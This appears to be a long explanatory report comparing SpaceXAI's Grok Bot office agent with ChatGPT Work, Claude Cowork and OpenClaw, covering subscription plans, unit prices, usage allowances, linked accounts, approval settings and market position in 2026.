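SuperGrok Heavy subscribers may have lost access to a free Cursor Ultra plan. In mid-August, they could link their account to Cursor and get the plan, normally $200 a month, free for as long as they kept paying for SuperGrok Heavy, according to Cursor's *Get access with SuperGrok Heavy*. On 21 August, Cursor rewrote its guide so that linking gave only Grok Bot usage, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026). It's unclear whether subscribers who had already linked their accounts kept the free plan.

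### Why did SpaceXAI widen access?

On launch day, Musk said a wider rollout tied to the Grok 4.6 model would come later that week, according to *XAI Opens Grok Bot Public Beta With Limited Access* (Hunt, 2026). *Grok Bot Public Beta Is Live* (Basenor, 2026) adds that Musk described an early, limited release with known issues to fix first. Grok 4.6 came out the day after launch, but Grok Bot didn't reach the first cheaper plans until nine days after that.

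Musk's remark explains the timing better than the price, since SpaceXAI could have let more people in without choosing a $20 plan. In its 21 August post, SpaceXAI said that early users found Grok Bot easy to start with, but didn't say why it chose those plans.

The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that SpaceXAI wanted many more users quickly. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which already had many paying customers, and giving them Grok Bot was an easy way to add users. Lower running costs seem a less likely reason, because in November Musk was still calling the cost of serving Grok Bot unsustainable relative to revenue.

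### The X Subscription

On 12 October, SpaceXAI began selling one subscription that covers Grok Bot, the Grok chatbot, Cursor's coding tools and the paid features of the social network X. SpaceXAI said in *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) that the subscription was open to new customers that day and would reach everyone over the next few days. Moon (2026) reported the launch the next morning in *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription*.

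The free plan and the $8 Plus plan don't include Grok Bot. The other three do, and the prices were still the same in late November. SpaceXAI's product page compares their allowances with Premium's, so readers can calculate each plan's price for the same amount of usage.

| Plan | Monthly price | Usage compared with Premium | Price per unit of Premium usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $30 | 1 | $30.00 |
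| Super | $100 | 3.5 times | about $28.57 |
| Ultra | $200 | 12 times | about $16.67 |

Super therefore gives a discount of only about 5% on each unit, while Ultra gives about 44%. Ultra costs twice as much as Super but provides more than three times the usage. These discounts apply only if the customer uses the whole allowance. Someone who needs twice Premium's allowance would pay $100 for Super, or $50 for each unit used.

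The company's *Pricing* page gives slightly different multiples. Relative to Plus, they are 4 for Premium, 15 for Super and 50 for Ultra. That makes Super 3.75 times Premium and Ultra 12.5 times, which lowers their unit prices to about $26.67 and $16. The product page may round down, but the difference doesn't affect the choice between plans.

SpaceXAI says the $30 Premium plan combines the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, which used to cost $90 a month together. But a person who wants only Grok Bot pays $10 a month more than Cursor Pro cost. In early November, Cursor still told people with older accounts that they could upgrade to Pro, so the $20 option hadn't completely disappeared.

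The entry price for teams fell again, from $40 per seat for the old Teams Standard to $30. Teams pay $30, $100 or $200 per seat, the same prices as individuals. Enterprises have to ask SpaceXAI for a price. In September, the company gave them two free weeks.

The plan names are easy to confuse. "Plus" doesn't include Grok Bot, but the older "SuperGrok Plus" can. "Premium" costs $30, while the old "Cursor Teams Premium" cost $120. "Ultra" and "Cursor Ultra" are different plans with the same price. In *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*, Parvez (2026) told readers on 8 November that they would first have to figure out "the jumble of subscription plans". That seems fair, since Cursor's billing guide for early November used a table of 15 situations to explain who had access.

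### What happens when the allowance runs out?

At launch, Grok Bot had its own weekly allowance, and SpaceXAI charged for further use by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. Older Cursor plans still work much like this, but The X Subscription uses a shared pool. The table shows the terms in November.

| | Older Cursor plans | The X Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly allowance | For Grok Bot only | Shared by Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps |
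| Further use | "On-demand usage", which Cursor adds to the bill | Credit that the user buys in advance |
| How to avoid extra charges | Turn off on-demand usage | Leave Auto Top-up off |
| How to cap extra charges | Set a monthly limit | Set a monthly limit |

A shared pool suits someone who barely uses the other products, because their Bots can have nearly all of it. A separate allowance is more convenient for a programmer, because it keeps coding and Bots from using up each other's share. With a shared pool, a programmer who spends most of it on coding by Wednesday may have nothing left for a Bot to do Friday's expense report. A busy Bot could also use up the pool overnight and leave the programmer without included usage in the morning.

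SpaceXAI says each new tier provides more usage for the money than the comparable old plan, including at least twice as much coding with the company's own models. It gives no such figure for Grok Bot, so existing Cursor Pro subscribers can't tell whether switching would get them more work from their Bots. Those who mainly use Grok Bot have a good reason to keep the $20 plan.

A team on an older plan can face unexpected charges because on-demand usage is on by default. An administrator who wants a fixed bill has to turn it off or set a monthly limit. Even with a limit, a Bot that reaches it mid-job can finish the job and go past it. Raising the limit allows more spending but doesn't increase the weekly allowance of included usage.

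If on-demand usage is off, Grok Bot stops when the allowance runs out and resumes when the next one begins. This prevents extra charges but could interrupt a job halfway through. Harsh's attempt to have a team of Bots plan a product launch ended this way in August.

### Linked accounts and free trials

People with an older Cursor account can link certain Grok or X subscriptions to it. Cursor's guide sorts these into three levels with equal Grok Bot allowances:

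- Cursor Pro, SuperGrok and X Premium+
- Cursor Pro+ and SuperGrok Plus
- Cursor Ultra and SuperGrok Heavy

Customers who subscribe to both Cursor and SuperGrok pay for both but get only the larger of the two Grok Bot allowances. Someone with Cursor Ultra at $200 a month and SuperGrok Heavy at a reported $300 would pay $500 a month and get no more Grok Bot usage than with Ultra alone. The second subscription may still be worth buying for other reasons, but not for Grok Bot.

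A link is permanent, so customers should check that they are signed in to the right Cursor account first. If they later upgrade SuperGrok, the larger allowance can take up to 24 hours to appear. The X Subscription needs no link because it already includes Grok Bot, according to Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot*.

Some accounts can also get a free trial, which provides a fixed amount of usage for up to seven days. One large job can use all of it, and SpaceXAI doesn't restore the credit if the user is unhappy with the result, so a sensible first test is one small job that the user already knows how to check. This trial never turns into a paid plan, but a separate App Store trial run by Apple does unless the customer cancels.

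### Why is it hard to predict what a job will cost?

The cost depends on how the Bot does the job, which the user usually doesn't know in advance. Entering an invoice through a connector might take three requests to the model. Entering the same invoice on the accounting program's website might take thirty, because the model needs new screenshots as it works. If the site signs the Bot out halfway through, the job takes even more requests. The user's message could be identical each time, so its length is a poor guide to the cost.

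Grok Bot chooses the model automatically, which makes the cost even harder to predict. At launch, the charge for extra use depended on both the model and the number of tokens, according to eesel AI. By 12 November, using Opus 5.5 didn't change the price per token, according to SpaceXAI's FAQ. But one model may still need more tokens than another for the same work, and the bill doesn't show which model was used.

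Software updates can also make an old estimate wrong. SpaceXAI made version 1.0 more efficient, so an allowance should go further than it used to, but the company didn't say by how much.

The most practical way to estimate a job's usage is to run it once and compare the remaining allowance before and after. For a routine, the user can then multiply the difference by the number of runs. A routine that starts every 15 minutes runs 672 times a week, so if each run used 0.15% of the weekly allowance, the routine would use up all of it. The same routine run once every weekday would use less than 1%. This is only an estimate, because a run that finds a problem will probably use more of the allowance than a run that finds nothing to do.

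## How does it compare with agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and others?

Grok Bot's closest rivals are OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Both came out before Grok Bot, and by November 2026 both could do office work in the cloud while the user's laptop was closed. Grok Bot still differs in that its Bots are long-lived, message each other and share one computer. It can also use websites that require a login, even when the user's computer is off. ChatGPT Work gained that ability two weeks after Grok Bot launched, but Cowork still needs the user's computer for it.

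### The main rivals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. It has plugins for services such as Slack and Google Drive and can run scheduled jobs in the background, according to *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (Revell, 2026). *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) reports that it uses the same underlying software as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It replaced an older product, which OpenAI has withdrawn, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

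Claude Cowork launched on 12 January 2026 as part of Anthropic's desktop app, according to Build to Launch's *What Is Claude Cowork?*. At first it worked mainly on the user's folders and documents. By late November, it ran tasks on Anthropic's servers and was also available on the web and phones, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

OpenClaw, the main open-source alternative, runs on a computer that its user controls, such as a spare desktop or a rented server. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) compares Grok Bot to a new MacBook, which is ready to use out of the box, and OpenClaw to Linux, which gives the owner more freedom but takes more work. OpenClaw 2.0, released in early September, narrowed the gap in ease of use. It can reuse a login for Claude Code or Codex, and much of the setup now happens in a browser app.

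The table compares the four as of autumn 2026. The details for the three commercial products date from October and November, and those for OpenClaw from August and September.

| | Grok Bot | ChatGPT Work | Claude Cowork | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | One cloud computer for all of a user's Bots | OpenAI's cloud or the user's computer | Anthropic's cloud, though some users can still choose their own computer | A computer the user owns or rents |
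| With the user's computer off | Keeps working, including on websites | Keeps working in the cloud, including on websites | Keeps working, but without a browser or local files | Keeps working only if it runs on a different machine |
| Signing in to websites | Saved logins, a secure form or takeover | A secure form or takeover | Through a browser on the user's computer | Depends on the user's setup |
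| Memory | Separate for each Bot, plus a few shared facts | A profile of the user and summaries of recent tasks | Shared with the user's Claude chats, with separate memory for projects | Files and notes on the computer |
| Several agents | Named Bots keep their roles and message each other | Helper agents within a task | Helper agents within a task | Possible, with more setup |
| Approval | Auto Review and the user's own rules | Asks before opening a new site or doing something hard to reverse | The user chooses between manual approval, an automated check and almost no checks | Depends on the user's setup |
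| Choice of model | None | Yes, among OpenAI's models | Not covered in Anthropic's Cowork guide | Yes |
| Price | From $30 a month for new customers | Included in Plus and above; Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month | Included in Claude Pro and above; Pro cost $20 a month earlier in 2026 | The user pays for the computer and the model |

Subscription prices are a poor guide to the cost of a job, because each subscription also covers other products and a long task uses far more of the allowance than a short one. Someone who already pays for ChatGPT or Claude may get one of these agents at no extra charge, which is a good reason to try it before subscribing to Grok Bot.

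### Which differences matter most?

**Working with the laptop closed.** Cowork can read Gmail overnight through a connector. But for a website with no connector, it needs a browser on the user's machine, with the Claude desktop app open. The app must also be open on the user's machine for Claude to use desktop programs, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. This computer-use feature was still in beta in November, and Team and Enterprise customers couldn't use it. Anthropic warns that there is no sandbox, or protective barrier, between Claude and the user's applications, and strongly advises against using the feature to manage financial accounts.

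Grok Bot clicks and types on a separate machine, so a mistake there is less likely to damage files on the user's laptop. It can still make mistakes in the accounts it has signed in to, such as sending a wrong payment.

A browser in a data centre can also fail on sites that work from the user's own computer. Shlok found that Amazon's US site rejected ChatGPT Work's cloud browser and that Google Photos kept timing out, but both jobs worked when he ran the agent on his own computer. Grok Bot has the same problem, and some users get around it by routing its traffic through their own machines. Cowork browses from the user's computer, so it should have this problem less often.

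**Keeping jobs separate.** In August, ChatGPT Work gave each task its own folder and didn't look in other tasks' folders unless the user told it to. Shlok guesses that OpenAI did this partly for safety, because an agent with free access to every file and conversation can do a lot of damage. Grok Bot is closer to OpenClaw, because all of a user's Bots can open the same files.

ChatGPT Work doesn't keep everything separate, though. When Shlok signed in to Google in one task, a new task was signed in too. Because tasks have separate folders, an older task can also keep working from an outdated copy of a file after another task updates it in the user's library. Cowork keeps the files it delivers but not its other working files, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

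Claude's memory is easier to check than a Bot's. Users can view, edit and delete what Claude remembers, while Grok Bot's users have to ask the Bot what it remembers and rely on its answer being complete.

**Approvals.** Cowork's Auto mode is the closest equivalent to Auto Review. An automated check blocks proposed actions that it classifies as unsafe. In late November, Auto was becoming the default on most plans, but Enterprise customers still started in Manual mode, where Claude asks for approval more often.

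Cowork is looser than Grok Bot about tools the user has already approved. If a user sets a connector's tool to "Always allow", Cowork usually skips the automated check for that tool, whereas Grok Bot's Allow rules don't override an objection from Auto Review. But Cowork is stricter about permanently deleting files, which always requires permission, even if the user has told it not to ask about much else.

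ChatGPT Work is the most cautious of the three about payments. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that asks for confirmation before a booking or payment, even on a site the user has already approved. A Bot can pay with a saved card without asking each time. OpenAI's default may be safer for shopping, though it still relies on the model recognising which actions are serious.

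### One weekly expense report, three ways

Suppose an employee files expenses every Friday at 5 p.m. Most receipts arrive in Gmail, but one hotel posts its invoices on a website that requires a login. The company's expense form is on another website and has no connector. Where the product allows it, the employee has signed the agent in to both sites. The employee closes the laptop at 4 p.m.

Grok Bot starts a routine at 5 p.m. and collects the receipts through its Gmail connector. It then opens the hotel's site on the hosted computer, downloads the invoice and fills in the expense form. If the employee has a rule that the Bot must ask before submitting a claim, an approval card appears on their phone. The card expires after 30 minutes, so an employee who misses it has to ask the Bot to try again.

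**ChatGPT Work** can follow almost the same steps. A scheduled task reads the receipts through a Gmail plugin, and the cloud browser opens the hotel's site and the expense form. OpenAI says the browser can reconcile invoices and update accounting records. The task should pause before submitting the claim because it involves money.

If the hotel's site has signed the employee out, Grok Bot can fill in a password saved in Vault and carry on. ChatGPT Work doesn't store the passwords that people type into its form, so it has to wait for the employee to sign in again. Grok Bot is therefore better suited to a job that has to finish unattended, but using it this way means trusting SpaceXAI with the password.

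**Claude Cowork** can collect the emailed receipts at 5 p.m. and put them in an Excel file with working formulas. With the laptop closed, it can't open the hotel's site or fill in the expense form. On Monday morning, the employee could open the desktop app and ask Claude to do the rest. According to Anthropic, scheduled tasks also can't use bank accounts linked through Claude's Personal Finance feature, so the 5 p.m. task couldn't use them to check the receipts against a card statement.

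If every receipt arrived by email and the company accepted a spreadsheet, the three products would do much the same job. The cloud browser matters only when part of the work is on a website with no connector. This comparison is based on the companies' claims about their products, so it doesn't show which would be best at reading a blurry receipt.

### Were Grok Bot's features new?

Most of Grok Bot's features weren't new in August 2026, but few products combined them in such a simple form. SpaceXAI's launch post has a section on how Grok Bot is different.

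| SpaceXAI's claim in August | What rivals already had | What rivals added later |
|---|---|---|
| Bots have a cloud computer and keep working when the user leaves | ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork both worked in the cloud | Cowork was still moving users to cloud-only tasks in November |
| Bots can sign in to websites that have no API | OpenAI's earlier agents could, but ChatGPT Work couldn't | ChatGPT Work added sign-in on 25 August |
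| Users can start with a message instead of building a workflow | ChatGPT Work also took requests in ordinary language | OpenClaw 2.0 simplified its setup in September |
| Several Bots can coordinate with each other | ChatGPT Work had helper agents within a task | OpenAI announced agents with ongoing responsibilities on 29 September |

The claim about the cloud computer was the least original. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already carried out tasks on a virtual computer, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Agent supercharges AI to carry out tasks*. Cowork moved to the cloud in early July, and its scheduled tasks could then run with the laptop closed, according to AI blew my mind's *Claude Cowork* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work the same week, about a month before Grok Bot came out.

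Grok Bot was briefly ahead of ChatGPT Work on website logins. When ChatGPT Work launched, its cloud browser could use only public pages, and a task stopped if the site needed a login, according to OpenAI's July guide. Grok Bot could sign in to websites from its first day. OpenAI added a sign-in form two weeks later, on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. Two earlier OpenAI agents, Operator and ChatGPT agent, could already stay logged in to websites, so the idea wasn't new when Grok Bot launched.

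The claim about several Bots is the best supported. ChatGPT Work could split a task among helper agents, but in August Shlok found that it had no agent to coordinate separate tasks. A chief-of-staff Bot does this. OpenClaw could support a similar arrangement, but users had to do more of the setup themselves.

OpenAI may have closed much of this gap since then. Seven weeks after Grok Bot's launch, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities. The page also links to an announcement, "Introducing dots", which may be about the same agents. If so, dots could be a closer match for Grok Bot than ChatGPT Work is.

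SpaceXAI also said that a Bot could learn a job by watching the user do it, but the company was still rolling out that feature in mid-November.

OpenAI already had shared agents when Team Bots arrived on 28 September. Its workspace agents ran in the cloud, remembered what they learned and could answer colleagues in Slack. In August, *SpaceXAI’s Grok Bot Lets Enterprises Rent $120-a-Seat AI Coworkers* (Ellison, 2026) listed them among Grok Bot's competitors.

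OpenAI has since moved into more specialised work with agents that operate healthcare software, which it announced on 16 November in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Using ordinary software through its on-screen interface is therefore becoming a standard feature of agents, and is unlikely to set Grok Bot apart for long.

### A late start, with help from Cursor

Analysts and journalists mostly agreed that SpaceXAI was behind in business AI. In July, The Information called SpaceX "late to the party" in both voice agents and models for coding and agentic work, but saw that month's releases as a sign that the AI unit wanted to do more than rent out computing power. After the Grok Bot launch, TNW called it Musk's answer to having fallen behind in agents. SpaceXAI had released its first coding agent only in May.

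The company was also courting banks, investment firms and other companies as customers to raise revenue and support the case that SpaceX was becoming an AI company, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克AI掉队后疯狂反扑，Grok Bot组队硬刚OpenAI* (2026) ("Musk fights back after falling behind in AI").

SpaceXAI named no competitors in its launch post, but it said that "most AI" leaves a job almost finished and that other tools may make users set up workflows first. In July, Musk had called Grok 4.5 "roughly comparable" to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but much faster, a fairly modest claim for a new model.

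Cursor gave SpaceXAI a way into companies that might not have considered Grok. Much of the Fortune 500 already used Cursor's coding tools, and Grok Bot uses Cursor's company login system and privacy settings, as Constellation Research noted at launch. A company that had approved Cursor for its programmers could probably add Grok Bot more easily than an unfamiliar product.

If a company's programmers like Cursor, the company may try Grok Bot in its finance department, but the finance staff will still judge it on whether it gets their invoices right.

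Constellation Research likened Grok Bot to a "user friendly OpenClaw" and thought SpaceXAI was betting on its easy interface and its ability to run many Bots at once. That fits McAteer's experience. According to Ellison, the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky also found it easier and "less scary to use" than OpenClaw. Constellation Research was wary of the early praise on X because SpaceXAI had given some people advance access.

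Trust may be a bigger obstacle than the interface. Software developer Michael Tsai quotes Dare Obasanjo on his blog, who had heard good things about Grok Bot from people he respects but refused to use it on principle. Tsai says he doesn't trust xAI or Meta with his data, but guesses that most people will ignore such worries if agents get results.

One early user told Business Insider that he still used Grok Bot but hadn't connected it to his email (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). That is a sensible precaution, but it rules out many of the jobs SpaceXAI advertises, including the expense report.

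### How many people use each one?

There are no reliable market shares for office agents, and the published user numbers count different things.

| Product | Reported users | When | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot | 800,000 paid weekly users | Early October 2026 | Some may have subscribed for another product |
| ChatGPT Work and Codex | 10 million users | About the end of July 2026 | Includes programmers who use only Codex |
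| Meta's Muse, a personal agent | More than 3 million weekly users | By early October 2026 | Not mainly an office product |

OpenAI almost certainly has more users than SpaceXAI in this market, but the figures don't show how many more. If three-quarters of the 10 million users were programmers who used only Codex, ChatGPT Work would have had 2.5 million.

The larger companies can also offer an agent to people who already use their chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September and, according to Shlok, planned to merge ordinary chat with ChatGPT Work by the end of the year. Anthropic was already combining chat and Cowork in November. Their customers may start using an agent without deciding to buy one, whereas most people still have to download Grok Bot as a separate app.

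### Buying models from a competitor

On 7 October, Musk said that SpaceX would choose the best model for each job, even if another company made it. He named Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Constantin reported that Grok Bot would therefore no longer run only on SpaceX's own models. Musk didn't say which jobs would go to which model.

This makes Anthropic both a supplier and a competitor. SpaceXAI also signed a computing agreement with Anthropic in May, so the two companies already had reasons to cooperate.

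The arrangement is good for Grok Bot's users if it works as Musk described. SpaceXAI doesn't have to make the best model for every job, and when Anthropic improves Claude, Grok Bot can improve too. Direct access to Suno could also solve a problem one user had in August, when the Suno website's checks for automated visitors kept the user's Bot from reliably making songs there.

It also leaves SpaceXAI dependent on companies it competes with. Anthropic could raise its prices or restrict access to a new model. SpaceXAI also has to pay Anthropic to use its models, while Anthropic's Cowork can do the same work with the company's own models, which makes it harder for SpaceXAI to compete on price.

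Musk promised "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome", but SpaceXAI has an incentive to send more work to its own models, which could save it money. Subscribers pay the same monthly price whether a job within their allowance goes to an expensive model or a cheap one. There's no evidence that SpaceXAI does this at the expense of quality, but users can't check, because Grok Bot doesn't show which model did the work.

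ChatGPT Work gives users more control. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, they can pick a model themselves or leave the choice on "Default". Someone could use a stronger model for a difficult contract and a lighter one for sorting receipts. But they have to know which model suits each job, and the strongest one may use up their allowance faster.

McAteer's engineering Bot partly gets around the fact that users can't choose Grok Bot's model. He told it to send design work to Claude Code, debugging to Codex and simpler jobs to Grok Build. He can therefore choose the tool that writes the code, but Grok Bot still chooses the model that reads his request and decides what to do with it.
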